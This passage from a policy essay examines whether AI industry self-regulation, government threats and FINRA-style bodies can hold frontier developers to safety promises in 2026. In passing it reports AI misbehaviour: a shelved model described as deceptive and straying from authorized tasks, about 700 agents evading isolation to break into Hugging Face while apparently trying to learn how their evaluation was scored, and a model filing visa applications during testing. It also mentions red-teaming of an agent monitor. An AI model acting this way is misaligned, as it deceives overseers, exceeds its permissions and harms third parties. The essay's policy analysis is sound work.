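In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a common method for rating jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, companies will be able to compare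 failures of their safeguards, which they must do before they can hold each other to a standard.

The Forum's three mandates are to identify good practice, support research and help members share information. None of these involves inspecting or penalizing members, so the Forum does not yet regulate them in Gunningham and Rees's sense. The Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, while Thomas puts the budget of FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, at $1.3 billion. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and the Forum has only six members, but $3 million still would not pay for many inspections.

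The Forum also has no equivalent of the meetings where nuclear chief executives answer to one another for INPO's evaluations. Its board has one representative from each member, mostly heads of policy or public affairs, and no chief executives.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The standards could remove much of the vagueness in the earlier promises, and the auditors might provide regular checks. But Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

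### Restraint without penalties

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the free-rider problem as seen by a company that does not want to bear the burden alone. The explanation also implies that Anthropic might have kept the promise if its competitors had made the same one. Anthropic and several of those competitors had belonged to the Forum since 2023, but the Forum had not made the pause a rule for all its members.

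No outside body could penalize Anthropic for changing its safety commitments. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes this point about an earlier revision of the company's safety policy, in May 2025. Rost asks whether outsiders can see what AI companies do, make them justify it and impose consequences, and concludes that voluntary commitments fail on all three counts. This conclusion rests on one person's ratings. Critics can still embarrass a company that weakens a promise, which is an informal sanction, but this did not stop Anthropic from doing so.

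Thomas's view that competition left Anthropic no choice is probably too strong, because OpenAI gave up a planned release seven months later. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, a senior safety official at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

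OpenAI's decision shows that a safety standard can stop a product even in a very competitive market. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. If it had released the model anyway, the Forum would have had no power to object. OpenAI may have lost little by stopping, since it brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A promise to stop for as long as necessary, like the one Anthropic abandoned, could lead a company to lose far more.

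In 2026 OpenAI also let two researchers, from the non-profit evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR published the results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which made the exercise more open in one respect than INPO's confidential ratings. It also partly answers Rost's complaint that outsiders know only what companies choose to tell them. But METR needed OpenAI's consent, and no industry rule requires other developers to accept similar inspections, whereas INPO requires its members to accept inspection.

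Employees come closer to enforcing a norm across the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of developing ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so losing enough of them harms a company.

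This pressure also has limits. The letter's signatories addressed the US government rather than the Forum, which suggests they did not expect the industry to solve the problem alone. A researcher who resigns in protest can no longer object from inside the company, so the company may have fewer people left who care about the norm.

### Does one company's accident hurt the others?

An incident in July 2026 was a small test of whether one AI company's accident harms the others, as happened with nuclear operators. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating through a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how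 the evaluation was scored.

Some of the consequences fell on OpenAI alone, which California later sued over the break-in, but others reached its competitors. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the break-in made work on the new standards body more urgent. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) linked the announcement to growing public fear of AI in general. The break-in was only one reason for that fear, so it is hard to know how much the break-in contributed.

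These effects were less damaging than those of Three Mile Island, but they do not refute Trout's prediction, which is about a catastrophe. The break-in suggests that a moderately serious incident at one company creates political trouble for the others without threatening their survival.

AI companies also differ from the old nuclear utilities in that they can win one another's customers. In the earlier illustration, an accident at one of ten firms costs each of them 100. If customers also leave the firm that had the accident, and each of the other nine gains 60 from them, those nine lose only 40 each, while the firm at fault loses 640. A precaution that costs 8 and cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points then saves the firm that takes it 12.8 on average, so the firm will take it without outside pressure. It saves each competitor only 0.8, which gives them little reason to spend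 money on policing it.

Competition of this kind can therefore make companies more careful but less interested in regulating each other. It works only if customers can tell which company was at fault and can switch to another. If a disaster led governments to restrict all advanced AI, customers could not switch, and all the companies would suffer together, much as the nuclear operators did.

Shared fate can also encourage an industry to hide its problems. Trout recounts that after the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge in court. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did. AI companies that feared for their collective reputation might have the same reason to keep an incident quiet.

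### Companies outside the Forum

The Forum includes most of the leading American developers, but Thomas notes that Elon Musk's xAI is not a member. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, gave three companies failing grades for safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026): xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. None of them belongs to the Forum, so the body best placed to apply peer pressure cannot reach the companies that, by these grades, need it most.

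Some outsiders have instead signed promises to governments, but these promises do not make them answerable to their competitors. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a White House commitment in September 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, present a further difficulty. A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards after a problem is found. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. An industry body would have to act before release, because expelling the developer afterwards would not affect the downloaded copies.

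According to 李, the planned standards authority's organizers do not expect to include Meta or many makers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who would have little say in its rules. If the standards are strict and membership is optional, the developers with the most to change will have the strongest reason to stay out, as some smaller chemical makers did.

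## Is the threat of government action strong enough to hold AI companies to their promises?

The threat is real but unreliable. As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI before it but has passed none. Federal and state officials can punish some broken promises, but the available fines are tiny compared with the cost of building a model. An AI industry body that caught a member breaking its rules would have no regulator to turn to, as the nuclear industry's INPO can turn to the NRC. Gunningham and Rees thought that a standing threat of intervention often makes self-regulation work better, but a threat that worries the whole industry may not be enough to make a particular company keep its promises.

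### Three bills and no law

Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organizations.

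The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and the government could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.

The threat has become more serious since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act, dated 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, as would a Senate draft (described in Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

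A company might still bet that no strong federal law will pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then be in control, but they will need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

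A threat of legislation also works only if companies would dislike the law. Several say they want one, and they have their own ideas about what it should contain. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the bill would let auditors certify themselves, require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic has since promised to revise the language on state laws. A company that expected to get a law like this would have little reason to fear legislation if self-regulation failed.

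### Punishing a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include a company that advertises a safety policy and then ignores it. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, so an inquiry can hurt a company before it finds any wrongdoing. But because the FTC enforces consumer law, it is better placed to pursue a false claim to customers than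 careless testing of a model that a company uses only internally.

California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). That argument does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. If California wins, carelessness will become more expensive for every developer, including those that have made no commitments.

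State laws come closest to enforcing the companies' own promises. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also govern frontier AI.

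SB 53 makes a voluntary commitment enforceable, but the company still decides most of what it commits to. It can also change those commitments if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, can therefore do so lawfully if it acts before the promise applies.

The fine is also small. By the earlier arithmetic, even if a company were certain to be fined $1 million, the fine would deter only a violation that saves it less than $1 million. Thomas notes that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so delaying one for a month could easily cost more than the fine. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might deter a company more than the fine would.

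### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

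On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

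Outside audits would improve on the unchecked commitments of 2023. The accord also covers xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which are members. Each signatory chooses its own auditor and apparently writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether they are strict enough.

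The task force is not a regulator. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair. In October the task force told companies to report incidents. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". The FTC could perhaps treat a broken pledge as deception, but it would have to build a case each time. The NRC could order the Peach Bottom reactors to shut down because the company needed an NRC licence to run them, but AI companies hold no comparable federal licence.

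### Restrictions without rules

The administration has nonetheless restricted models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in mid-2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The task force's first "action" followed a single incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

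The Fable 5 episode proves that the government can impose a much larger cost than a $1 million fine. But a penalty makes companies careful only to the extent that being careful makes the penalty less likely. In the ten-firm illustration, skipping a precaution saves a firm 6. Suppose that a government restriction costs a firm 100. If officials restrict half of the careless firms and none of the careful ones, carelessness costs an average of 50, and every firm will take the precaution. If they restrict half of the careless firms and 45 per cent of the careful ones, perhaps because they have poor information or a political grudge, the precaution reduces a firm's average loss by only 5. It is then no longer worth taking. The earlier condition becomes

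(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *F* > *c* − *b*

where *q*₁ is the chance of a penalty for a firm that breaks the rules and *q*₀ the chance for a firm that keeps them.

A predictable backstop keeps *q*₀ close to zero. It also strengthens the industry's self-regulatory body, which can warn members what will happen if they ignore its rules. INPO could do this because nuclear operators had a good idea of how the NRC would treat a company that INPO expelled. The Forum cannot give this warning, because whether a company faced a restriction would not depend on whether it followed the Forum's rules.

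Erratic pressure may make companies less willing to accept a regulator. Anthropic's draft bill would make models very hard to block, and Hashim attributes this to the company wanting to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch" that had already targeted it.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Thomas would replace this improvisation with a supervised self-regulatory organization, an industry-run body that every frontier developer must join and whose rules and penalties a government agency oversees. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, works this way. It writes rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes go through public comment and often take a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A member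 can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

In April 2026 Thomas suggested turning the Frontier Model Forum into such a body. In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further tests, and poor results would mean more safeguards or no release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and fine the company. If the Forum failed to act, the supervising agency could sue.

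The table compares the main features with the present position and shows which condition for effective self-regulation each would supply.

| Feature | Position in December 2026 | Condition it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Companies can stay out of the Forum and the accord | A partial substitute for collective interest, since no firm could free ride by staying out |
| Detailed rules that an agency approves | Mostly general promises and company frameworks | Shared norms |
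| Examinations by the body's staff | Auditors that each company hires | Monitoring |
| Fines, suspensions and bars | No industry penalties | Sanctions |
| An agency that can act if the body does not | Case-by-case intervention | A predictable shadow of the state |
| Independent governors and public comment | Outsiders have no formal role in the Forum's decisions | Some third-party pressure |
| Antitrust protection | Legal risk for joint penalties or delays | Freedom to agree on norms and sanctions |

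Without antitrust protection, a court might treat the leading developers as a cartel if they agreed to delay a dangerous kind of model. Brokers can agree on standards of conduct through FINRA without this risk because Congress has passed a law allowing it. Thomas thinks the president could give AI companies some protection sooner by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement. The government could also make compliance with the body's standards a condition of federal contracts.

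By July, Thomas had changed parts of the design. The April version gave every member a seat on the board. In the later version, members elect the industry's representatives, and independent governors outnumber those representatives by two or three. (FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.) Any developer whose model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train would have to join. Only a handful of models meet that threshold. The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the Commerce Department. The supervisor could require the industry to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate.

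Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to an industry-funded body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States, so the plan would provide monitoring before it dealt with free riders.

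Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The SEC has long experience supervising such bodies, but Thomas doubts that it has the technical knowledge to judge cyber and biological threats. Thomas also finds enforcement the least developed part of the various proposals, which do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. The White House was reviewing the Treasury plan in July, but the accord it signed in September was voluntary.

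### Capture and entrenchment

An AI body might have only a dozen members, all rich and politically influential. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, and his safeguards are independent governors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. A dozen companies should also be easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

Nguyen and colleagues are less confident that independent governors would be enough, because the governors' conflicts of interest can change over time. They compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. They would keep industry money from influencing the writing of standards and have public-interest institutions do the testing. Thomas would instead put a levy on suppliers of computing power, so that no developer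 had much influence over the budget. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are members of the Forum and also among the largest suppliers, so the levy would reduce their influence less than it might seem.

Established companies might also write rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas replies that compliance adds little to the already high cost of a frontier model, and that newcomers could object during public comment. This reply is fairly persuasive for a start-up that trains its own frontier model, since it would join the industry body and have a vote, but less so for companies that deploy open-weight models, which would have to follow the supervisor's rules without taking part in the body.

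Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a similar accusation against a plan for ordinary legislation, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it should control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

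Anthropic has an interest in how Congress writes the rules, and its October draft would have suited it well. But a power to block training would first affect the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and a compulsory wait would slow them more than the companies behind them. Sacks was happier with the voluntary accord and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei signed it too but called it only "a start".

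### Expertise and foreign rivals

Governments have few people who understand frontier models well. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which an industry body could pay and the civil service could not. Companies could also lend their own staff to the committees that draft the rules. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same money and hiring freedom, but says it never has.

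Even with better pay, public and private evaluators could give only provisional verdicts at first because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, there is no settled science of measuring what frontier models can do. Evaluators also see only what each company chooses to show them, so Nguyen and colleagues would tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access, including access to unreleased models.

Strict American rules might drive customers to foreign models. Thomas would bar cloud services and other suppliers from offering a foreign model in the United States until the body had certified it, and would give foreign companies no vote. Companies could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on a register of tested models. Determined individuals would evade these rules, but Thomas expects them to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume. The rules would not affect how a foreign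 company trains its models or sells them elsewhere. In the long run, countries could test their own companies' models and accept one another's approvals. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would readily trust an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats for those governments.

### Delay and the case for direct regulation

Self-regulation can also delay a law, as when the American Petroleum Institute persuaded the government to postpone an offshore safety rule in 1991. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed on social media by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. The White House accord could also delay legislation, since Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. So far, it has not stopped the drafting of bills. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published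 their outline seven weeks after the accord, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act two weeks after that.

One of those sponsors, Representative Sara Jacobs, said in a statement that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). FINRA does police its own industry, though under supervision.

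A better argument for direct regulation is that the industry's interest differs from the public's. Thomas admits that, without pressure, the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The supervisor would have to know enough to demand more, so the government would still need much of the expertise it lacks. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would acquire some of it by working inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model without waiting for an industry body to act.

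Thomas replies that direct regulation has become too political. After the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal regulator may change course when the party in power changes. The president could not remove the industry body's board, but would control the body's supervisor, which in Thomas's design could veto board candidates, edit the rules and withhold approval of the budget.

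Either approach would need an act of Congress to work fully, and then time to take effect. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months.
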